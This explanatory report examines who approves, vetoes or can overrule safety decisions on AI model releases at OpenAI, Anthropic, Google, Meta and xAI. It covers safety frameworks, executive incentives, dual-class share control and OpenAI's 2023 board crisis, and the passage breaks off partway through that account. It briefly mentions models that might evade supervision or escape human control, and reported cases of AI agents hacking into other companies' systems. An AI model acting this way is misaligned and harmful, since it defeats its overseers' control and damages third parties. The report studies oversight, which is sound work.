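# Board oversight and independent review of safety decisions at frontier AI companies

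## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is safe enough?

A frontier AI company develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data during training. Its makers cannot predict everything it will be able to do, so they test it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all assess whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, and whether people could lose control of it.

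A safety decision is a decision to train, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw a model in view of such risks. The companies make these decisions themselves, mostly under rules they wrote, although much of the harm from a wrong decision would fall on people outside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, covers severe harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. It therefore matters who inside a company makes the decision and who can overrule that person.

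### From training to withdrawal

Engineers train a large model over weeks or months and save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. They can test the model at each checkpoint, and the company can decide whether to continue training. Company rules for this stage differ considerably. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) makes acceptable risk a condition for development as well as release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* contains a similar condition, but only for models in the highest of its three risk classes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more permissive. It allows a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability to continue training if the company judges that the model is adequately protected against theft and tampering. The company assesses the safeguards against misuse later, when it wants to deploy the model.

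Next, the company's own staff usually use the new model to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it. Allowing internal use is a safety decision too, because a model that evades supervision could do damage from inside the company's systems. Google DeepMind requires a review before "high-risk internal deployment" of a model whose stealth or AI research abilities have crossed a threshold. It doesn't require one before internal use of a model whose danger lies in misuse, because it says background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. OpenAI applies its framework to internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around the company's oversight.

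Then the company may release the model to some customers. Google did this with Gemini 4 Argon, its leading model of autumn 2026. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that trusted cyber defenders got access first, with paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan to follow. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them before attackers have the same tool. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) lists such trusted access among the safeguards, alongside training and monitoring.

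General release followed on 13 October 2026, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Some companies go further and publish some models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run those models. Outsiders may then be able to remove the safeguards.

The last decision is whether to restrict or withdraw a model already in use. A company can switch off its own service, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied, so this option barely exists for an open model. xAI reserves the right to shut a system down temporarily if leaving it running would "materially and unjustifiably" raise a risk. Google DeepMind promises to send important changes in its safety argument back for review after release, but its review procedure has no test for when a model must be withdrawn.

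### How a company is governed

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors, which oversees the company and appoints and dismisses its chief executive. The chief executive chooses the other executives, and together they make most of the decisions. Directors meet only a few times a year, so they leave detailed oversight to small committees, such as one for the accounts and another for risk. Oversight depends heavily on independent directors, who are not executives and have no material tie to the company that would bias their judgment. Some shares can carry more votes than others, so founders can sometimes control the election of directors with a minority of the shares.

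OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains for Anthropic in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The directors decide how much weight each interest gets, and the legal form does not itself require anyone to check a model before release.

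The two companies have also changed who picks the directors. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's commercial company, yet it appoints and removes all of that company's directors. At Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Stokel-Walker adds that Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

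Google, Meta and SpaceX have more conventional structures. Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, has the top board. xAI, which develops the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public in May 2026, its securities filing covered xAI's business and legal risks (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*). The directors of these groups oversee a great deal besides AI models, including search, advertising and rockets.

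### Four powers that are easy to confuse

Saying that a committee "oversees" safety tells an outsider little, because the word can cover four different powers. An adviser studies the evidence and makes a recommendation that nobody has to follow. The decider makes the choice. A veto holder can block that choice but usually can't replace it with another. Someone who can dismiss the decider may influence every decision that person makes, but the power to dismiss does not in itself stop any of them.

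*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how four groups at OpenAI handled safety decisions in 2024. The Preparedness Team, a research group, tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff. The panel chose which cases to send to the company's leaders and the board, and could recommend safeguards. The leaders made the decision, but the board could veto it or order a different one, and could also dismiss the chief executive.

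Formally, this gave the board the final decision. Caputo objected that the chief executive appointed the panel's members after only consulting the board. Members rotated every year and had no protection against removal. If the Preparedness Team saw a danger and the panel did not, the panel could recommend no action. The board would then have had little reason to use its veto, since it learned about risks from groups that the chief executive controlled. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments to the panel, that members be protected from removal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth. He accepted that this would slow the company down and cost money that could otherwise go into useful products.

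OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later, while most of the directors who had voted against him left. Directors who remember this know that they can lose their own seats if they try to dismiss a chief executive. Dismissal is also a drastic response to a dispute about one model, where a delay of a few weeks or an extra safeguard may be all that is needed.

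### Safety frameworks, risk reports and the three lines

Most of what outsiders know about these powers comes from safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which model risks they test for, which safeguards they apply and who decides. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including all five discussed here.

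The frameworks share a basic logic. The company sets a threshold by describing a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model against it. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company cannot rule out that it has, the company must apply safeguards such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users, and securing its weights. The company then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable. For the most serious cases, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a particular use. Testing informs the final judgment but cannot replace it, so it matters a great deal who makes that judgment.

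A risk report is a company's written assessment of the risks of its models and its reasons for proceeding. Companies use different names for these reports. Meta publishes "preparedness reports", while OpenAI writes a "Safety and Security Model Report" and publishes further details in a "system card". Meta promises its report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so the public learns the reasons for a release at about the time it happens, too late to object beforehand.

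Banks and other firms that handle large risks often divide risk management according to the three lines model. The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for its risks, which at an AI company would be the researchers and product teams. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who check what the first line does. The third is internal audit, which tests whether the controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. The purpose of the model is to give the board this separate source of information, because directors would otherwise hear about risk only from the managers they are supposed to oversee.

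### Google's procedure

Google DeepMind uses two kinds of threshold. A "Critical Capability Level" marks the point where a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A "Tracked Capability Level", new in the April 2026 version, is lower and covers significant but less than severe harm. The misuse thresholds cover weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Separate thresholds cover models that could speed up AI research or escape human control.

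The company does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. Its testers set alert thresholds below the critical level to warn them before a model reaches it. Later versions need a new assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. A small release, for example to a few trusted testers, may go ahead without the assessment if reviewers find the remaining risk acceptable.

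When a model reaches a threshold, staff develop safeguards, try to break them and write up the residual risk, with a safety case if the level is critical. The model cannot be released externally until "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. For the thresholds on AI research and loss of control, the same rule applies to high-risk internal use.

Those reviewers have wide discretion. They may consider how many people will have access to the model, how often similar misuse has happened, and what competitors offer. Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if another company's public model is equally capable and has weak safeguards. This reasoning has some merit, since a criminal who can already use one dangerous model gains little from a second, but it also means that the least careful company can lower the standard for the others. Google acknowledges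 that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

Google does not specify in its framework which office or people make up the governance function. The one-paragraph chapter on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but does not name the person or body at the top of the escalation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, calls the chapter thin and finds that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability, though it welcomes the new lower thresholds and stricter security.

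Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), which covers responsible AI across the company, identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. This forum is presumably the governance function, or a large part of it. Google does not explain in that passage who sits on the forum, whether it votes, or who can reverse its decisions.

The same passage describes an Artificial General Intelligence Futures Council. Artificial general intelligence is hypothetical AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work. Senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board sit on the council, which is the closest thing to a board role in Google's published account. The council advises the board and management, offering "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term opportunities and risks, but Google does not mention it having any part in approving particular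 models. The framework provides for review by "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" only when Google updates the framework, and it does not specify whether Alphabet's board is one of those bodies.

### Meta's procedure

Meta is much more specific about the people involved. It published the current version of its framework in April 2026, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as more rigorous than the old one. Meta calls the procedure's three stages "anticipate," "evaluate and mitigate," and "decide."

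At the start, staff compare the planned model with similar ones and hold workshops, with outside experts where relevant, on how someone could use it to cause a catastrophe. Testers then examine the model, typically in a version without safeguards, to establish the worst case. On the basis of their results two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, place the model in one of three classes:

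- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios that Meta has defined. Meta may deploy it.
- **High:** deployment could substantially contribute to such a scenario. Meta may deploy the model only after safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower.
- **Critical:** continued development alone could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment would make one possible that nothing else would and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting. Development, too, may then continue only if the risk is acceptable.

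Even at the critical level, Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The same two executives oversee that protection.

In the final stage of Meta's process, research or product teams review the residual risk, joined if needed by reviewers from several disciplines. Either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then asks for more tests, demands more safeguards or approves the model. A later passage on accountability suggests a stricter rule, in which the Director carries out the process under the Chief AI Officer's supervision and deployment takes place with the Chief AI Officer's approval. If this stricter reading is right, the Chief AI Officer has the final say within the procedure. Meta does not say what happens when the two disagree.

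Meta also refers to a "Lines of Defense" model but does not assign teams to the lines. The Director of Alignment and Risk does much of what a second line would do, yet works for the executive who approves releases. An internal governance function periodically reviews risk management, as internal audit might, but Meta's description of it does not say that it reports to the board. The chapter on accountability mentions the board once, giving it a general duty to oversee "product and regulatory compliance". No step in the release procedure requires a board member's consent. Employees who believe the company is breaking its framework can report this anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. Their reports go to the governance function and also to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, the two people whose decisions an employee is most likely to question.

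Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) documents one release decision. Muse Spark Contemplating is a version of Meta's Muse Spark model that reasons for longer and coordinates several AI agents on one problem. Testers could not rule out that the model would help with chemical or biological weapons if it had no safeguards, so Meta rated it high risk in that field. Meta judged that safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and released the model in June 2026. The model scored 95.4% for refusals on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biological requests. Meta's framework gives at least 80% refusals or safe answers on this test as an example of an acceptable result.

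Meta did not repeat every test. For cyberattacks, it relied largely on its earlier study of Muse Spark and on the new version being available only through a chat window, without the tools an attacker would need. That may well be reasonable, but choosing which tests to skip is also a safety judgment, and Meta's own teams made it. Meta names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as key decision-makers, working with legal, policy, risk and compliance staff. Its account does not mention board directors. A month later, Meta followed the same process with another model, which was rated high risk before safeguards and moderate or lower after them, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

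### SpaceX's procedure

SpaceX's framework is the one its subsidiary xAI put into effect on 30 June 2026. xAI does a full risk assessment at least once a year and may do smaller ones when it updates a model, after a serious incident, or when the grounds for accepting a risk have changed. Staff list the possible risks, then use evidence from research, past incidents and tests of the model to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. After release they watch for signs of misuse.

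xAI then compares each risk, and all the risks together, with its criteria for acceptance, and adds a safety margin. It may develop, sell or use the model only if the result is acceptable. If it is not, xAI can limit the full model to trusted partners and government agencies, add controls for certain users, or start the assessment again. Taken literally, this is the broadest of the three companies' commitments, because it covers development and every kind of use.

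xAI's framework includes a test for releasing a model, but xAI does not state who applies it or who makes the final decision, which reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company designates "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but gives them no stated authority over a release. The framework's section on governance is a single paragraph about legal compliance and internal reviews. It gives no role to any executive, safety council or board, and the framework does not mention SpaceX, which owns xAI.

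### Who decides and who can overrule

| Company | Who advises | Who decides on a release | Who can veto the decision | Who can dismiss the decider | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or a person designated instead | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Board of the commercial company; the Foundation appoints and removes its directors | Stokel-Walker |
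| Anthropic | Not covered in the source | Not clear from the company's share-sale prospectus | No explicit duty to defer to the board found in the prospectus | Board, for the chief executive; the trust appoints four of seven directors | Stokel-Walker |
| Google | Safety, legal and compliance reviewers; the Futures Council on long-term questions | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Nobody named; unspecified "escalation procedures" | Management; Alphabet's board can dismiss the chief executive | Google DeepMind; Google |
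| Meta | Research and product teams, other reviewers as needed | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named; the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director | Management; the board can dismiss the chief executive | Meta |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | SpaceX, as xAI's owner | xAI |

The entries on dismissal for Google, Meta and SpaceX are based on ordinary company law because their frameworks do not cover it. Company law also gives a board more power than the veto column shows, since directors can normally instruct the chief executive to stop a dangerous release even if the safety framework does not provide for that. But they must know about the release in time, and the release procedures of Google, Meta and xAI do not require management to tell them.

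Unlike the other companies, OpenAI has a board committee with explicit power to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI's deployment rules are in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework. Under the OpenAI framework for legal duties, the committee sees important changes to that framework. The board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees the largest risks for European purposes.

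Anthropic likewise sets out its procedure for individual models in a separate policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The prospectus for its share sale does not establish who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a decision.

Companies may have oversight practices that their published documents don't describe. Alphabet's directors may hear about every major model before release, and somebody at xAI certainly decides whether a model is safe enough. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, made the general point to Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little. Outsiders can't tell whether a board questions management closely before each release or only reads about the release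 in the news.

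## Should one executive have the final say?

An executive has the final say on a safety decision if nobody else can block it before it takes effect. OpenAI's chief executive decides on releases but formally lacks the final say, because a board committee can halt them. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer appears to have the final say within the release procedure, although Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, can presumably overrule that officer. A company's rules can give one person the final say, but a founder with enough shareholder votes to replace any director who objects has it regardless of the rules.

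### The case against a single decider

When a company releases a model, it collects the revenue, while people who never used the model may suffer much of the harm. This can distort the company's decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a release would earn a company $2 billion but has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, which is less than the release would earn.

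| Illustrative figures | Company | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected loss | 0.1% of $1 trillion = $1 billion | 0.1% of $10 trillion = $10 billion |
| Net result | Gain of $1 billion | Loss of $8 billion |

With these figures, the company profits from any release with less than a 0.2% chance of disaster, but society gains only if the chance is below 0.02%. An executive who maximises the company's profit will therefore release models with a risk between those two values, even though society would be better off without them.

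The example assumes that courts would make the company pay out everything it owns. If victims struggled to prove which model an attacker had used, the company would expect to pay less and find the release even more attractive. The example also ignores customers' benefits. If customers gained more than $8 billion on top of the company's $2 billion, the release would be worth the risk for society too.

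Adding more decision-makers doesn't solve this problem by itself. Directors who care only about shareholders would do the same calculation as the executive and approve the same release. A veto helps here only if its holder has a duty, or at least a reason, to count harm to outsiders.

Executives' pay can strengthen their incentive to release a model. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the June 2026 version of the prospectus for its share sale, the board granted chief executive Elon Musk 1 billion restricted shares in January 2026. He earns them in stages as SpaceX's market value passes milestones starting at $500 billion, but only once a colony of at least a million people lives on Mars. The only financial measure in Alphabet's executive pay programme is shareholders' return compared with that of other large companies. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement*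 (2026) shows that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, earned double the target number of shares from one award because that return was so high. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 and no bonus or new shares, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), but he already controls about 342 million shares, whose value depends on the company's success.

Alphabet's pay committee argues that long-term share awards make executives careful, because a disaster would reduce the value of their own shares. This argument is reasonable for harm the company would pay for, but in the example, $9 trillion of the harm would fall on other people and would not lower the share price.

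Even an executive with perfect motives will make mistakes. Suppose an executive wrongly approves one dangerous model in ten. If a second person with a veto makes the same mistake equally often but independently, the two will let through only one dangerous model in a hundred. Most of this gain disappears if both rely on the same summary, since they will tend to miss the same dangers. Several companies also build comparable models at the same time, so the public is exposed to the judgment of the most optimistic executive among them.

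Another objection would apply even to an executive who never made mistakes. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) points out that nobody elected OpenAI's Sam Altman to choose how much risk the world should accept. Nobody elects the heads of drug companies either, but they need a regulator's approval before they sell a new drug. Austin complains that a handful of executives and officials settle the rules for AI in private meetings, and that the officials favour speed too. A board veto would do little to answer this objection, because the public doesn't elect directors.

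### The case for a single decider

In an emergency, somebody may have to act before a committee can meet. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An executive who learns of such an attack should be able to shut the agents down at once. Letting one person stop a model doesn't conflict with a veto over releases, because a company can require two approvals to release a model and only one to withdraw it.

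Some emergencies call for a fast release. Defenders may need a new model to repair flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and each day of review gives the attackers more time. A company can give the veto holder a deadline of a few hours, or agree in advance to let a small group of trusted defenders use the model while the review continues.

A second argument is that one named decider makes responsibility clear. An executive who alone approves a release knows that she will have to answer for it and can't blame a committee. Giving someone else a veto can preserve much of this clarity if the two roles are distinct. The executive answers for the proposal and its evidence, and the veto holder answers for a separate written judgment on whether the risk is acceptable. Being responsible also makes people careful only if they have something to lose. A founder who controls the board's seats has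 little reason to fear dismissal, so this argument is weakest at companies that one person controls.

Executives also tend to know more about AI than their directors do. Five of SpaceX's six non-executive directors are professional investors, though three of those five trained as engineers. Meta's 2026 nominees included the heads of DoorDash, a food delivery company, and the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Such directors could easily misread the results of a biological weapons test. However, deciding whether to release a model also requires judging how much risk other people should bear, and technical skill doesn't settle that. Chief executives also rely on specialists for the technical part, and directors could hire their own.

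The strongest argument for giving one executive the final say is that an executive whom investors cannot dismiss is free to resist pressure to release models quickly. Investors may apply that pressure because they fund the enormous sums AI companies spend on computing. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Meta's board defends Zuckerberg's extra votes similarly, arguing that the share structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

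Yet the same protection covers an executive who wants to move faster than investors do. A person who can only block releases can't force one on a cautious executive, but investors who can dismiss that executive might, as might veto holders who can do so on investors' behalf. A company can therefore guard against such dismissals and still let a veto holder block a release the executive wants.

These arguments are good reasons to have one executive who proposes releases and can stop a model immediately, but much weaker reasons to let that executive release a model that a well-informed veto holder considers too dangerous.

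### What a veto costs

Vetoes can also block safe models by mistake. If two people must both approve a release, and each independently blocks one safe model in ten, together they will block 19% of safe models. Five such people will block 41%. Each additional veto holder catches fewer dangerous models than the one before, while the total number of safe models blocked keeps rising.

A veto may block a model that would have helped people. Amodei expects AI to do great good in areas including medicine, science and poverty reduction, and people could die if a useful medical model were delayed by several months. A company can also be too cautious without a veto. If the company in the earlier example expected to earn only $500 million, it would refuse the release because its expected loss is $1 billion. It would refuse even if customers stood to gain $20 billion, twice the expected harm to society.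 A veto cannot correct that mistake because it can only prevent releases.

Veto holders also have a personal reason to be too careful. Everyone will know if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but if they delay one that would have led to a new treatment, the patients who miss out will probably never find out why. This bias is tolerable when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible, but it leads to poor decisions about minor updates or low-risk products.

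Shared decisions can also weaken everyone's sense of responsibility. An executive may propose a riskier release because they expect the committee to catch any problems, while committee members may assume that the executive, who knows more, has already dealt with them. After an accident, each can blame the other.

A company can limit these drawbacks by having one veto holder instead of several, restricting the veto to models that cross a serious risk threshold, and setting a deadline for each review. The veto holder should give written reasons and say which further test or safeguard would change the decision.

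### What executives and the public have said

In an interview that Austin quotes, Altman said that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI can offer them. He was explaining why OpenAI differs from Anthropic on strict safety guardrails, and he also mentioned people's freedom to make their own choices. His general point is hard to dispute, since every powerful technology has done some harm. But Altman leads a company that profits from AI's benefits, and his remark does not settle how much harm is acceptable or who should set the limit.

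Amodei puts more emphasis on restraint. He argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He believes companies can build AI safely, but says "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't explain in that passage who at Anthropic would make this judgment, or what would happen if he and the directors disagreed.

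Amodei doesn't ask the public to rely on his judgment alone. He accepts that commercial competition can push companies to lower their standards, and he calls for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits. He also wants the law to limit the speed of AI development and to provide for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Some of these measures would reduce his own discretion as well as his competitors'.

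After the companies had signed a voluntary safety agreement, Zuckerberg said at the White House on 29 September 2026 that they had agreed to develop "robust internal controls", according to The Straits Times. A company can have such controls and still leave the final decision to one person.

In a nationwide US poll by Reuters/Ipsos from 17 to 20 September 2026, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said that slowing AI development would be good. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reported that Americans in CBS's own poll that month wanted to slow development but not stop it.

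On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies. According to Austin, the question included the condition "even if it slows down AI development". The same poll found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place.

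In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 8 October 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

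These polls used different questions, so the gap between 55% for a slowdown and 63% for a pause may reflect wording more than opinion. None of the results shows whether people would rather have a board or a chief executive decide on a release. But the support for independent standards suggests that few Americans would be satisfied if company insiders alone made the decision.

### Who controls the votes

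Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX are public companies, but their founders hold a class of shares with extra votes. At Meta and Alphabet, each of these Class B shares carries ten votes, while an ordinary Class A share carries one. Anthropic's founders also have a voting majority on general matters, although a trust appoints most of the company's board.

| Company | Who controls the votes | Share of votes | Independent directors, by the company's own count | Who can remove the chief executive |
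|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive and chairman | 60.8% on 1 April 2026 | 11 of 12 nominees | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, founders and directors | 27.4% and 25.3% on 6 April 2026 | 7 of 10 nominees | The board, whose members Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, chief executive and chairman | About 82% after the June 2026 share sale | 5 of 8 | Holders of most Class B shares, which means Musk |

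Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes with only about 13% of its shares, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The page describes a shareholder proposal for Meta to publish voting results separately for each share class, so that investors could see whether ordinary shareholders agreed with him. Meta's board opposed this proposal and a separate one on the two-class structure itself. Meta is a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* still commit it to a board with an independent majority.

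Alphabet differs because the shareholders with the most votes do not run the company from day to day. Pichai holds less than 1% of the votes, so he could not save his job by replacing directors. Page and Brin together have 52.7%, enough to decide any ordinary shareholder vote, but neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed about a dangerous model, the other shareholders could settle the matter. Alphabet also has an independent chair, while Zuckerberg and Musk chair the boards that oversee them.

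SpaceX gives its founder the most protection. Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five of eight. Musk holds about 91.6% of the Class B shares. All shareholders vote together on the other three seats, but Musk has about 82% of those votes, so he can choose the whole board. Under the company's charter, only holders of a majority of the Class B shares can remove him from the board or his leadership positions.

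This last rule is unusual. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Reuters that the board normally decides whether to remove a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board (Deccan Chronicle, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*). Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* says that boards at other founder-controlled companies typically keep the formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, even if the founder can defeat them afterwards.

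An independent director at SpaceX may still have long-standing links with Musk. The company counts Ira Ehrenpreis as independent, although he also sits on the board of Tesla, where Musk is chief executive. It also counts Luke Nosek, who, like Musk, co-founded PayPal. The stock exchange's independence test mainly concerns a director's ties to the company, so a director can pass it and still find it hard to tell a friend or long-time business partner that his company's model is too dangerous to release.

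Investors have complained about this structure. In a June 2026 letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors warned that buyers of ordinary shares would have little or no voice in the company's governance (CII, 2026). Mark Uyeda, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, takes the view, as Epstein summarises it in *Public Company, Private Control*, that anyone who dislikes SpaceX's governance should not buy the shares. That may be an adequate answer for investors, who can read the terms and decline to buy, but it doesn't protect people who own no shares and could still be harmed by one of the company's AI models.

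### What directors can do when the founder can replace them

Even if a chief executive controls the shareholder vote, a majority of directors can normally order him to delay a release, because directors keep their legal powers until they are removed. He can replace those directors at the next annual meeting, and sometimes sooner, but doing so after a safety dispute would attract attention from regulators, employees and the press.

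First, the directors need information that doesn't depend on the founder. SpaceX's audit committee can hire any advisers it thinks it needs and approve their fees, so it could in principle pay outside specialists to examine a model. However, its listed duties cover accounts, auditors and legal compliance, and SpaceX planned only one other committee, for pay and nominations. The board can create more committees. Meta set up a risk and strategy committee in 2025, and Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee that October. Either could question management about a release, but Meta's covers what Meta calls "core strategic business risks", and Alphabet's covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. With those remits, both committees could give little attention to harm that the company would never have to pay for.

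Directors who lose an argument can have their objections recorded in the minutes, which may later matter to a court or a regulator. They can also resign. US securities rules require a public company to disclose a director's resignation over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, so a director can warn people outside the company by resigning. But resigning also removes a critic from the board.

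Shareholders can sometimes sue directors or executives who breach their duties. This would be harder than usual at SpaceX, because its bylaws contain rules on arbitration and on which courts may hear a dispute. Such lawsuits mostly protect the company and its investors, so people harmed by a model would need to bring their own claims.

Dismissing the chief executive is a board's most drastic option, and SpaceX's board doesn't have it. Meta's directors could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, but he could then elect a new board that would reappoint him. Even a board with full legal authority can fail to make a dismissal last, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

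Directors at a founder-controlled company can therefore delay a release and warn outsiders about it, but they can't block it for long if the founder is determined to release it. A founder could change this by giving a veto he cannot cancel alone to a safety committee whose members he cannot remove. Without such a commitment, a lasting veto would have to come from outside the company.

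## What did OpenAI's board know before it dismissed Sam Altman?

No founder controlled the votes at OpenAI in November 2023, and the directors had clear legal power to dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but could not prevent his return less than a week later.

The directors gave almost no details when they dismissed Altman. Much of what outsiders now know comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed in 2024. He accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The suit was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the verdict doesn't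 settle whether Altman misled his directors. Musk controls a competitor, and his lawyers looked for evidence that would damage Altman. But the witnesses testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could question them, so their accounts deserve more weight than the earlier anonymous leaks.

### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a commercial subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholder could vote the directors out, and the directors chose new members themselves. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 but had no seat on the board. In testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who became a director in 2018, described OpenAI as "structured to resist pressure from investors". But the structure could work only if the company's leaders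 kept the board informed.

By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at the company, and Brockman chaired the board. The independent directors were McCauley, Adam D'Angelo, who founded the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Three other directors had left earlier that year, which reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. Sutskever and the three independent directors could now outvote Altman and Brockman if all four agreed.

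In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not believed it feasible. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### The memo and the vote

In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. He considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He talked to Altman about whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. The Wall Street Journal later reported that some directors believed Altman had given one of them the misleading impression that another wanted Toner gone.

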